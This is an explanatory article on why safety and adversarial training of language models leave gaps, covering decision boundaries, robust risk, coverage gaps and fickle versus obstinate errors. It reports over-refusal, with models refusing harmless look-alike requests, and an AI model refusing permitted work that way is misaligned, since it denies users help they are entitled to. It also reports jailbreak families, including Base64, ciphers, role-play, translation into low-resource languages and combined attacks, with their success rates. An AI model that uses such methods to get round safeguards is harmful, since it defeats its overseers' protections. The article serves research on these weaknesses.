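# Why adversarial training and safety training leave gaps: the variety of harmful inputs and the shape of learned decision boundaries

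## What are adversarial training and safety training meant to achieve?

Adversarial training is meant to make a machine-learning model more reliable by training it to handle inputs altered to make it fail. Safety training teaches a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Both use a finite set of examples, and developers count on the model to treat new inputs as it learned to treat similar old ones. That fails when a kind of harmful request has no counterpart in the training data. It also fails when the line the model has learned between refusing and answering is so uneven that a small change of wording moves a request across it.

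### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into classes. Most classifiers first compute a number, called the score, and use it to choose the class. With two classes, a positive score means one class and a negative score means the other. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the model switches from one decision to another. An input's margin is its distance from the nearest point on that boundary, so an input with a large margin can change a lot before the decision changes.

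Research on images showed that accurate classifiers can have very small margins. Szegedy and others found that a change too small for the eye to notice could make a good image classifier name the wrong object, and that the same altered picture often fooled classifiers with a different design or different training data. Such pictures are adversarial examples, meaning inputs altered, often slightly, so that a model gets them wrong even though the right answer has not changed. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) followed soon after and reported tests on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One type of network misread about 1% of the ordinary digits but 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

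### Safety training as a decision to refuse or answer

Safety training sets a similar task, with prompts instead of pictures. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) write $\Omega$ for all prompts on a topic and $H$ for the harmful ones. The ideal rule $T(x)$ equals 1 (refuse) when the prompt $x$ is in $H$ and 0 (answer) when it is not. A trained model instead refuses with a probability $B(x)$ between 0 and 1, and one can place its decision boundary where $B(x)$ crosses one half.

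A model can err by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, usually because the harmless request resembles a harmful one. The second error is called over-refusal. López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse manipulative political requests. Its refusal rate for these requests rose from 9% to 85%, and its rate of unsafe answers on three broader tests fell from 26% to 0.1%. But on a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, its refusal rate also rose, from 2% to 74%. Much of the apparent gain in safety may therefore have come from pushing the decision boundary outwards in all directions. In another comparison, they added pairs of requests on the same subject, one harmful and one harmless, to the training data. On new pairs, refusal of the harmless requests fell from 33% to 4%, while refusal of the harmful ones fell only from 92% to 88%.

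A model that refuses fewer harmless requests need not answer correspondingly more harmful ones. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), the rates of over-refusal and of harmful answers had almost no correlation across 21 models ($r = -0.032$). One model, Airavata, refused 41% of harmless requests and still complied with 12% of harmful ones.

Some users look for places where the boundary is wrong. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Jailbreaks that alter requests in the same general way, such as by translating them or adding role-play, form an attack family. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Users can also come across inconsistencies in the boundary without any special skill. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and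 colleagues (2025) gave two prompts to o3, a model made by their employer, OpenAI. Both asked for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnic material. The model fully answered the neutrally worded prompt but refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. This is called local instability, which means making different decisions on inputs that are close together and mean the same thing. The example is a single pair, and the second wording arguably hinted at a worse purpose, but the information requested was identical.

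OpenAI responded by changing the target of the training. Yuan and colleagues report that, from GPT-5 on, the company set the reward for each answer as the product of two grades between 0 and 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness. A clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, but a model can get a good reward by giving general information and withholding the dangerous detail. Refusing and answering in full are then the two ends of a range. The simpler picture of a boundary between refusing and answering still fits a good deal of current practice. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes training that lets the company move the model's refusal boundary towards caution for users it has flagged as high-risk.

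Developers now report both kinds of error. OpenAI found that Astra did better than its predecessor on each. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Trained refusals are only one layer of protection. OpenAI also runs separate classifiers over the traffic and looks for abuse afterwards.

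### The objective of adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make its average loss on the training examples small. The loss is a measure of how wrong an output is. Adversarial training puts a simulated attacker inside this procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that has become standard. For $n$ training examples it reads

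$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ L(\theta,\ x_i+\delta,\ y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its right answer, $\theta$ denotes the parameters and $L$ is the loss. The perturbation set $\Delta$ contains the alterations that the simulated attacker may make. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed alteration $\delta$ that gives the highest loss. The outer minimum is the training, which searches for parameters that keep this worst-case loss low.

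In one round on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the attacker could change any pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

1. Take a batch of training images and shift each one at random within the allowed range.
2. Compute how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel, and move every pixel by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. Bring back to the limit any pixel that has strayed more than 8 from its original value.
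3. Repeat the second step until it has run seven times.
4. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels, and go on to the next batch.

The last step uses the label of a nearby point for an input that no human has labelled. This is safe only if nothing in the perturbation set changes the correct label, an assumption that Goodfellow and colleagues had spelled out.

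The strength of the attack used in training also matters. Goodfellow and colleagues used a one-step attack, and training against it cut the error on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that when the allowed changes were large, networks trained against one-step attacks had no resistance to attacks of many steps. They trained their own networks against many-step attacks. Under the strongest attacks in their tests, their digit network still classified 89% of images correctly. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 46% correctly, compared with 87% on unaltered photographs.

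If the worst loss were small for every allowed alteration of every input, no allowed attack could succeed. But the procedure checks only the training examples. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, distinguish two averages. The expression after the minimum sign above, the average over the training set of the loss under the worst allowed alteration, is the empirical robust risk. The same average over all inputs that the model may meet, weighted by how often they occur, is the population robust risk:

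$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\Big]$$

where $q$ is the distribution of those inputs and their answers. Training lowers the first and users experience the second. Hu and colleagues trace the failures to two causes: the search for the worst alteration may be imperfect, or the training set may represent the inputs poorly. Better attacks in the inner loop help only with the search. With images, too, what a network learns about resisting attacks carries over badly to new pictures, and *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) stresses how much depends on the amount of training data.

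For language models, the perturbation set often consists of small shifts in the embedding, the list of numbers a model uses internally to represent a piece of text. The aim is a safe output for any prompt. A coverage gap is a kind of harmful input that the training data does not represent and on which the model fails. Developers can create such gaps through the way they make their data. When López-Ávila and colleagues had a model write its own refusals for training, it produced no acceptable refusal for 20% of the harmful prompts at the first attempt. The usual procedure would have dropped those prompts, quite possibly the hardest ones, without anyone noticing. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the share of prompts without an acceptable refusal to 0.2%.

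### Two meanings of "smooth"

Researchers often say that they want a smoother model, and the usual measure is the Lipschitz constant: the largest rate at which a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If a score $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, then

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\ \le\ L\cdot \text{dist}(x,x')$$

for any two inputs. This gives a guaranteed margin. The boundary lies where the score is zero, and a score that changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance cannot get from $f(x)$ to zero in less than $|f(x)|/L$. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, need the limit only near the input. If the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1, and changes by at most $1/r$ per unit within a distance $r$, then every input within that distance gets the right class. The guarantee is useful because finding a network's exact accuracy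 under the worst allowed alterations is, in general, computationally intractable.

A low Lipschitz constant does not ensure that the boundary is in the right place. Dividing every score by 100 reduces the constant a hundredfold without changing any decision, and a model that refuses everything has a constant of zero. A good boundary does not require a low constant either. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives the example of a classifier that jumps from one class to another exactly halfway between two training points from different classes. The jump is infinitely steep, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists, but each point can move almost half the distance to the other before the decision changes. The ideal rule $T$ is just as steep at the edge of $H$. Safety depends on whether a model's boundary lies where the meaning changes, which is a separate property from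 how fast its output changes.

### An example in the plane

Suppose that every request is a point in the plane and that the harmful ones fill a disc of radius 1. One minus the distance from the centre is a perfect score, because it is positive inside the disc and negative outside. Its Lipschitz constant is 1. A point 0.7 from the centre scores 0.3, which is also its margin.

Now suppose all the training examples come from the right half of the plane. On the left, the model has learned nothing about refusing and answers everything, which is the coverage gap. On the right, it refuses everything inside an edge with forty teeth that zigzags between radius 0.9 and radius 1.1. The harmful examples nearest the edge are at radius 0.95, one behind the tip of each tooth, and the nearest harmless ones are at radius 1.05, one outside each notch. The model gets every training example right, but if harmful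 requests are equally likely anywhere in the disc, it answers 53% of them, 50% in the left half and 3% in the notches. The teeth also extend outside the disc, so the model refuses some harmless requests, which is over-refusal. The jagged edge also causes local instability. At radius 0.95, a point behind a tip and a point in the next notch are both harmful and less than 0.04 apart, but the model refuses the first and answers the second.

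Adversarial training with alterations of up to 0.05 repairs the right side. The allowed alterations of each example fill a small disc around it that stays on the correct side of the true edge. Neighbouring examples are less than 0.1 apart, so their discs overlap and leave no room for the teeth. If the training succeeds, the learned edge has to run between radius 0.98 and 1.02 there. Limiting the Lipschitz constant to 1 has the same effect if each training example must also score at least 0.05 in the right direction. Neither method helps much on the left side. The harmful point halfway between the centre and the left edge is at least 0.5 from every training example, which is ten times the largest allowed alteration. The empirical robust risk can therefore be zero while the model still answers about half of all harmful requests.

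New examples from the left half have the opposite effect. If the model fits them as it fitted the old ones, it refuses on both sides, but its decision boundary is jagged all the way round.

| Training | Harmful requests answered | Radius of the edge where examples exist |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, right half only | 53% | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Adversarial, right half only | about half | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| Ordinary, both halves | 6% | 0.9 to 1.1 |
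| Adversarial, both halves | under 4% | 0.98 to 1.02 |

A larger perturbation set would not make up for the missing examples. Alterations of up to 1 would reach well into the left half, but around a harmful example near the edge they would also include harmless points almost as far out as radius 2, and the model would learn to refuse those. The problem is also easier in the plane than with real requests, because distance in the plane tracks meaning fairly well, whereas a request and its translation into another language mean the same thing but may have no words in common.

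## Why can't a finite training set cover the variety of harmful requests?

Language models see far more kinds of text in pretraining than in safety training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the internet. Safety training comes later and uses a much smaller set of requests and answers. The finished model can therefore read and answer many kinds of request that nobody has taught it to refuse, like the harmful points in the left half of the plane.

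### Mismatched generalisation and competing objectives

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, called this problem mismatched generalisation. It occurs when pretraining covers a kind of input that the safety data does not, so the model's abilities extend to that input but its refusals do not. Their clearest example was Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models had learned it in pretraining, but the safety data probably contained no harmful requests in that form. Translation, ciphers and unusual output formats can have the same effect.

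The other cause of failure that Wei and colleagues identify is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. In one class of attack, the user sets rules for the form of the answer that a normal refusal would break. The model must then either disobey a harmless-looking instruction or forgo its normal refusal. When they reversed the rules but kept the harmful request the same, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 fell from 25% to zero, which supports their explanation.

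"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tested 30 methods of presenting harmful requests, including a control that left them unchanged, on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models in spring 2023. The 32 requests came from the developers' own tests. When the requests were unchanged, GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Claude answered none. Under the combination of attacks that worked best on each model, GPT-4 answered 94% and Claude 84%. For every request, at least one method worked on each model.

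Claude's results also show that training against one family of attacks can stop attacks of that kind. Anthropic had apparently trained the model to refuse harmful role-play, and a popular role-play attack that worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 worked on none with Claude. Claude even refused a harmless control request in the same role-play. Other kinds of attack still worked on Claude.

A more capable model can have more gaps of this sort, because an attack may fail on a weaker model only because that model cannot read it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest model in the study, could not make sense of 91% of the requests in Base64 and gave harmful answers to 3%. GPT-4 could read them and gave harmful answers to 34%. GPT-4 was confused by most requests in a simple letter cipher, but Wei and colleagues expected that a later model might understand them.

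All three models are now obsolete, but Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on newer ones in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*. They rewrote text character by character under a fixed, reversible rule, taught models to read and write the result, and compared the effects on abilities and refusals. The cleanest case is Llama 3 8B, a small open model that they taught with harmless examples only. Before this training, it could do nothing with the rewritten text, useful or harmful. Afterwards, it solved 67% of mathematics problems in ordinary text and 64% in rewritten text, so nearly all of its ability carried over. Its rate of harmful answers was 1.7% in ordinary text and 40.3% in rewritten text. The low rate in ordinary text shows that the training had not erased the model's refusals.

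The effect also appeared in commercial models that learned the rule from examples in the prompt, without further training. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of harmful answers rose from 2.3% to 43.0%, while its scores on three ability tests fell by 7 points or less. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate rose from zero to 12%. The highest commercial figure, 74.3% for GPT-4.1 mini, is harder to interpret because a tenth of its retraining examples were harmful ones in rewritten form. Li and colleagues used only 100 harmful requests per test and only character-level rules, so their percentages are weak evidence of how often ordinary users would meet such a gap.

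### Where the safety data runs out

Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, explain these causes within a single framework. In this framework, each passage in the space of a model's pretraining text has one score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and another for harmfulness. The safety data covers two much smaller regions of this space, one containing answers marked as helpful and the other containing answers marked as harmful. Competing objectives arise where the two regions overlap, because an answer there is both helpful and harmful. Mismatched generalisation arises outside both regions, where the model has knowledge but no safety examples.

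A third cause is what Peláez-González and colleagues call lack of robustness. Some parts of the harmful region contain safety examples, but too few to determine the model's behaviour, so small alterations to a request can change the model's decision. In the example in the plane, the toothed edge on the right showed this failure, and the empty left half showed mismatched generalisation. The example had no counterpart to competing objectives because its model had only one aim.

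The difference between having no examples and having too few is a matter of degree, and it depends on what counts as the same kind of input. A harmful request in Tajik could be a new kind of input or a thinly represented case of a familiar one. The three causes still have different remedies. New kinds of example can cover a region that had none, and more examples near the decision boundary can make it less irregular. For competing objectives, Wei and colleagues doubted that more data or larger models would be enough, because the conflict is part of the training objective. The training of GPT-4's predecessor InstructGPT, for instance, rewarded good answers but also penalised the model for moving away from its pretrained behaviour. Their own results suggest that this view is a little too pessimistic. Claude had learned to resist several role-play attacks, which exploit competing objectives,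 so training can evidently resolve particular conflicts even if the general one remains.

### Two errors in the robust risk

The distinction between poor coverage and weak training attacks can be made exact. Let $\hat R(\theta)$ be the average loss that a developer actually sees in adversarial training, with the alterations that the simulated attacker managed to find. With $R_{\text{emp}}(\theta)$ for the empirical robust risk, the gap between the population robust risk and this observed loss splits in two:

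$$R_{\text{pop}}-\hat R \;=\; \underbrace{\big(R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{emp}}\big)}_{\text{data error}}\;+\;\underbrace{\big(R_{\text{emp}}-\hat R\big)}_{\text{search error}}$$

Hu and colleagues attribute failures to poor coverage, which the data error measures, and imperfect search, which the search error measures. The search error cannot be negative, because no search can find a loss above the maximum. They argue that adversarial training for language models has mainly tried to reduce the search error and has not addressed the data error.

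Image classifiers show how large the data error can be. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it correctly classified nearly all the altered training pictures. It classified only 47% of unseen altered pictures correctly, similar to the result in the tests by Mądry and colleagues. The same type of simulated attacker altered both sets of pictures, so a weak search cannot explain the drop.

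Hu and colleagues also divide harmful prompts into two classes. Let $\tilde q(x)$ be the share of pairs with prompt $x$ among all natural-language pairs of prompts and harmful answers, and let $\tilde p_\theta(x)$ be the same share when a particular model supplies the language. A data-specific prompt has a high $\tilde q(x)$, which means it is a natural way of asking for something harmful. Their examples are translations and changes of tense. A model-specific prompt has $\tilde q(x)<\tilde p_\theta(x)$, which means it is more likely to draw a harmful answer from that model than natural language would suggest. Most automated attacks, such as those that tune a string of characters against one model, produce model-specific prompts.

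Different models learn from much the same text, so Hu and colleagues expect data-specific prompts to work on many models and model-specific prompts to work mainly on the model they were made for. In their tests, natural prompts generated to fit harmful answers transferred to five other models more often than tuned strings did. But some unnatural prompts also exploit gaps that models share. Harmful requests in Base64 are very rare in natural text, yet the Base64 attack succeeded at similar rates on GPT-4 (34%) and Claude v1.3 (38%).

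### Counting the combinations

A rough count shows how little of the possible variety a training set contains. Take 100 harmful behaviours, such as helping with a particular crime. Let a user ask for each in any of 50 languages, in 3 tenses, with 20 framings (as fiction, say, or as a question about history) and in 10 notations, from ordinary spelling to various codes. These invented but modest numbers give

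$$100\times 50\times 3\times 20\times 10 \;=\; 3{,}000{,}000$$

combinations. Hu and colleagues trained on 16 generated prompts for each of 100 behaviours, or 1,600 in all. If each was a different combination, they would make up about 0.05% of the total. One further choice with ten options would reduce the share to 0.005%.

The count proves nothing by itself, because a model may generalise to combinations that it never saw. Someone who can recognise a threat in English and can read French needs no separate lessons in French threats. If a model likewise learned to see past each language, tense, framing and notation separately, it would need examples of only $50+3+20+10=83$ things. How far 1,600 prompts go depends on how much the model has to see together:

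| What the training data would have to include | Number of items | Most that 1,600 prompts can include |
|---|---|---|
| Every language, tense, framing and notation | 83 | All |
| Every pair of a language and a framing | 1,000 | All |
| Every trio of a language, a framing and a notation | 10,000 | 16% |
| Every complete combination, for every behaviour | 3,000,000 | 0.05% |

There is some evidence that models do learn reusable parts. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that most jailbreaks reuse a common set of skills, and that a compact dictionary of these skills can account for attacks that were not used to build it. They also found that training on varied combinations of the skills gave strong protection against unseen jailbreaks. Variety seems important. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), training on a single attack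 gave limited protection against unseen ones, whereas training on a mixture protected the model against all the attack variants tested, using harmful requests that were not in the training data.

Research on the inside of models points the same way, up to a point. A refusal direction is a pattern in a model's internal activity that researchers can add to make the model refuse or remove to make it comply. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), the question was whether such a direction, extracted from one language, also works in others. According to Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, the earlier work found almost perfect transfer, but it included only one language, Yoruba, for which digital text and tools are really scarce. Ivanova added three more and gave the same harmful requests to Qwen2.5-14B, an open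 model:

| Language | Harmful requests not refused | Separation of harmful from harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

The last column measures how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie inside the model, from 0 for overlapping groups to 1 for fully separate ones. These scores suggest why a shared refusal mechanism is not enough. When Ivanova added the English refusal direction by hand, the share of Tajik requests that the model failed to refuse fell from 92% to 43%. The model could refuse in Tajik, but harmful Tajik requests hardly stood out from harmless ones and so did not trigger a refusal. Her figures count every answer other than a refusal, including useless ones. In Belarusian, where she also measured harmful answers, the model failed to refuse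 24.7% of requests and gave harmful answers to 16%.

Combining attacks can also make them succeed on requests where each one fails alone. Wei and colleagues tried three simple attacks on Claude v1.3, which succeeded on 0%, 16% and 38% of the 32 requests. All three together succeeded on 66%. Even if the separate attacks had never succeeded on the same request, they would have covered only 54%, so at least four requests must have succeeded only with the combination. Neither the count nor the reply to it accounts for how much a particular model generalises, and the measurements so far differ between kinds of alteration.

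### Why resisting alterations can take more examples

Even a training set with no missing kinds of input may be too small. Schmidt and colleagues proved this for a very simple problem, in which training and test examples come from the same source. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers from one of two overlapping clouds. A fair coin decides the label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and the example is then

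$$x = y\,\theta^{*}+\sigma g$$

where $\theta^{*}$ is the centre of the positive cloud, $\sigma$ is the spread and $g$ is a list of $d$ independent random numbers from the standard bell curve. The learner does not know $\theta^{*}$. Its length is $\sqrt d$, so a typical entry has a size of about 1. The spread is at most $c\,d^{1/4}$ for a small constant $c$, which means that in high dimensions the noise in any one entry can be far larger than the signal.

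A single example is nevertheless enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label to get $w=yx$, which is $\theta^{*}$ plus noise, and classifies a new $x$ by the sign of $w\cdot x$. For a new positive example, with its own noise $h$,

$$w\cdot x \;=\; d\;+\;\sigma\,\theta^{*}\!\cdot(g+h)\;+\;\sigma^{2}\,g\cdot h$$

The first term is the signal. The second is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ in size, and the third about $\sigma^{2}\sqrt d$, because random errors in many entries largely cancel. At the largest allowed spread, the third term is about $c^{2}d$, so a small enough $c$ keeps it well below the signal. Schmidt and colleagues show that the error is then at most 1%, with high probability over the draw of the one training example.

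Now let an attacker change every entry of a new example by up to $\varepsilon$. The learner averages $n$ examples, which leaves an estimate $w=\theta^{*}+(\sigma/\sqrt n)\,g$. The attacker's best move is to push each entry against the sign of the matching entry of $w$. This lowers the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of those entries, which is at most about

$$\varepsilon d\left(1+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

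The errors in $w$ no longer cancel, because the attacker can exploit each one separately. If $\varepsilon$ is at most a quarter, the first part removes at most a quarter of the signal $d$. The second part stays small only if $\varepsilon\sigma/\sqrt n$ is small, which requires $n$ to be of order $\varepsilon^{2}\sqrt d$ when $\sigma=c\,d^{1/4}$. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) gives a shorter version of this argument.

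The upper bound on the number of examples needed depends on the size of the alterations, $\varepsilon$. One example is still enough when $\varepsilon$ is at most $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$. From there up to $\varepsilon=\tfrac14$, a constant times $\varepsilon^{2}\sqrt d$ examples are enough for a robust error of at most 1%. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so $d=3072$ and $\sqrt d$ is about 55. In that dimension, one example is enough up to $\varepsilon\approx0.034$, and the bound grows by a factor of about 55 between there and $\tfrac14$. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so it doesn't give the absolute number of pictures needed.

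Schmidt and colleagues show that no learning method can succeed with far fewer training examples if $\sigma=c_1d^{1/4}$ and each entry of the centre is drawn at random from the standard normal distribution. Whenever $n$ is below a constant times $\varepsilon^{2}\sqrt d/\log d$, every method has an expected robust error of almost one half, about as bad as always giving the same answer.

1. After $n$ examples, everything that the learner knows about the centre amounts to a best guess $\bar z$ and a remaining uncertainty. As far as the learner can tell, new positive examples scatter around $\bar z$ and new negative ones around $-\bar z$.
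2. With few examples the guess is cautious. Each entry of $\bar z$ is a random number with a typical size of $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^{2}+n)}$, and the largest of $d$ such entries is about $\sqrt{2\log d}$ times as big.
3. If even the largest entry is below $\varepsilon$, the attacker may subtract $\bar z$ from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both clouds then have their centre at zero, and nothing the learner knows can tell them apart.

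Setting the largest entry equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $n$ gives the bound. The attacker needs only one alteration per class, and that alteration works against every method trained on those examples. A shortage of shared data alone can therefore cause transfer between models, which Hu and colleagues treat as a sign of data-specific prompts.

### What carries over to text

The result depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied examples whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$, a rough model of the black and white pixels of handwritten digits. There, too, one example can be enough for ordinary accuracy. It can also be enough for robust accuracy if the classifier first rounds every entry to the nearer of the two values, which undoes any alteration smaller than 1. In their experiments, a similar step greatly reduced the number of digit images needed for robust training but made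 no significant difference with the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

No such theorem gives the number of prompts that a language model needs. Words are discrete, and translating a request does not amount to a small change in each of $d$ numbers. Adversarial training on embeddings is closest to the theorem's setting, but nobody has shown that harmful and harmless requests form two such clouds there. A pretrained model also starts with a great deal of knowledge, and Schmidt and colleagues point out that prior knowledge of the right answer could get around their lower bound. The lesson that does carry over is that good results on ordinary test prompts do not show that a training set is large enough for the model to withstand an attacker. In the two-cloud problem, a fixed shift in the distribution of new examples does as much damage as an attacker who reacts to the individual model.

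A method similar to the rounding trick could work for some alterations of text. The rules that Li and colleagues used are reversible, so a system that knew the rule could restore the plain request before deciding whether to refuse. It could also translate requests into English from languages it reads well. Neither method helps with a framing that changes the apparent purpose of a request, because there is no plain original to restore. Wei and colleagues add that whatever checks the requests must be about as capable as the model it protects, since a filter that cannot read Base64 cannot recognise a harmful request written in it.

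## How settled is the right answer for a given request?

Adversarial training relies on label preservation, the assumption that no allowed alteration changes the right answer. This assumption nearly always holds for small changes to photographs but often fails for changes to requests, because one word can turn a harmless question into a harmful one. People also disagree about the right answer to many unaltered requests.

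### When an altered picture keeps its label

People rarely disagree about which digit a picture shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) reports that all the human raters agreed on 98 of 100 ordinary MNIST digits. A program then altered digits by moving each one towards a similar picture of a different digit, changing no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most raters saw a different digit in 37% of the altered pictures. When one of the researchers altered the digits by hand under the same limit, the share was 88%.

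Whether the original label is still correct therefore depends on the size of the change. The CIFAR-10 training described earlier allowed changes of up to 8 out of 255, or about 0.03. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25 out of 255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 pictures, so the usual limit is fairly safe but could not be much larger.

A robustness guarantee can mislead if the limit on changes is too large. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network mathematically proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits, the network's answer matched the original label 96% of the time but the human raters' label only 63% of the time. On 50 digits altered by hand, it matched the raters' label 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network would keep the original label even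 after changes that led people to choose a different one.

### Fickle and obstinate errors

Write $T(x)$ for the right answer to an input, as before, and $M(x)$ for the model's decision. Suppose that the model is right about $x$ and that someone changes $x$ slightly to $x'$. Two opposite errors are then possible, which Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call fickle and obstinate:

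$$\text{fickle: } M(x')\neq M(x),\ T(x')=T(x)\qquad \text{obstinate: } M(x')=M(x),\ T(x')\neq T(x)$$

A model is fickle if it changes its decision when the input's meaning stays the same, and obstinate if it keeps its decision when the meaning changes. Adversarial examples in the usual sense exploit fickleness, which adversarial training is designed to reduce.

Chen and colleagues give a harmless example from a task in which a model must classify whether two questions ask the same thing. One question was "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" and the other asked for the main difference between digital and analog. BERT, a small language model from 2018, correctly labeled them duplicates. Changing "digital" to "digitized" in the first question changed the model's answer, which was a fickle error. When "difference" was changed to "sameness" instead, the model gave the same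 answer as before with 97.6% confidence, which was an obstinate error. Each edit replaced one word, so a limit on the number of changed words would allow both or neither.

Tramèr and colleagues show that this is a general problem. Take an input $x$, a second input $x_1$ with the same right answer, and a third input $x_2$ with a different one. Suppose that the chosen measure of distance puts $x_2$ closer to $x$ than $x_1$. Adversarial training covers everything within some radius of $x$:

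1. If the radius is too small to reach $x_1$, the training does not protect $x_1$, and the model may make a fickle error there.
2. If the radius is large enough to reach $x_1$, it also takes in $x_2$. The training then teaches the model to give $x_2$ the wrong answer, which is an obstinate error.

No radius avoids both problems. A better measure of distance would, but it would have to place each input closer to every input with the same right answer than to any input with a different one. Finding such a measure is as hard as solving the whole task, because anyone who had it would need only one labelled example per class and could give each new input the label of the nearest example.

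Chen and colleagues tested the trade-off on BERT with a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They attacked the model by swapping in synonyms, which should preserve the answer, and antonyms, which should change it. SAFER and A2T are existing methods of training against synonym changes. Their own method, balanced training, teaches the model to represent a sentence close to its synonym version and far from its antonym version.

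| Training | Synonym attacks that succeed (fickle) | Antonym attacks that succeed (obstinate) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER gave the best protection against synonyms but made the antonym problem worse. The A2T result suggests that protecting against synonyms doesn't have to do this, since A2T gave a moderate gain against synonyms and left the antonym rate about the same. The percentages are also somewhat uncertain because the substitutions do not always affect meaning as intended. Chen and colleagues note that replacing "race" with "competition" in a phrase about the human race changes its meaning, although a list of synonyms may allow it.

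A jailbreak that only rewords a harmful request exploits a fickle error, in which the model changes its response although the right response is the same. In an obstinate error, the model keeps its response although the right response has changed. Claude v1.3 made an obstinate error when it refused a harmless request because it came in a familiar role-play. Paraphrase tests can find only fickle errors, while training on matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests also addresses obstinate ones.

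Ordinary test scores may not reveal obstinacy. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a simplified dataset. The right answer depends only on the sign of a first feature, which is always $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$. A second feature, always $+1$ or $-1$, has little to do with the answer in general but nearly always agrees with it in the curated data researchers collect. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.99 can reverse the sign of the first but not the second. The most robust classifier on this data therefore ignores the feature that defines the right answer. In safety data, a topic such as explosives could act like the second feature if nearly every training request about it is harmful. That would fit the result of López-Ávila and colleagues, whose training made a model refuse many more harmless requests that looked dangerous.

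### What the wording of a request leaves out

Someone who asks "How do I get into my car without a key?" has probably locked the keys inside. Someone who asks the same question about "a car" could be a thief, a locksmith or a novelist, and the wording is not enough to tell which. The right answer can also depend on earlier turns in the conversation. "How long does it take to work?" is harmless after a question about yeast but may not be after a question about poison.

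*CASE-Bench* (Sun et al., 2025) measured how much such context matters by pairing each of 450 risky-looking requests with one safe and one unsafe context and asking about 21 people to judge each pair. Context had a large and statistically significant effect on their judgments. The models, especially the commercial ones, disagreed with people most noticeably in the safe contexts. But some requests have a settled answer. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) reused this material but left out four of its 45 categories. In one, crimes against children, people had judged every request unsafe in both contexts. In the other three, which included evading the police, context had made little difference.

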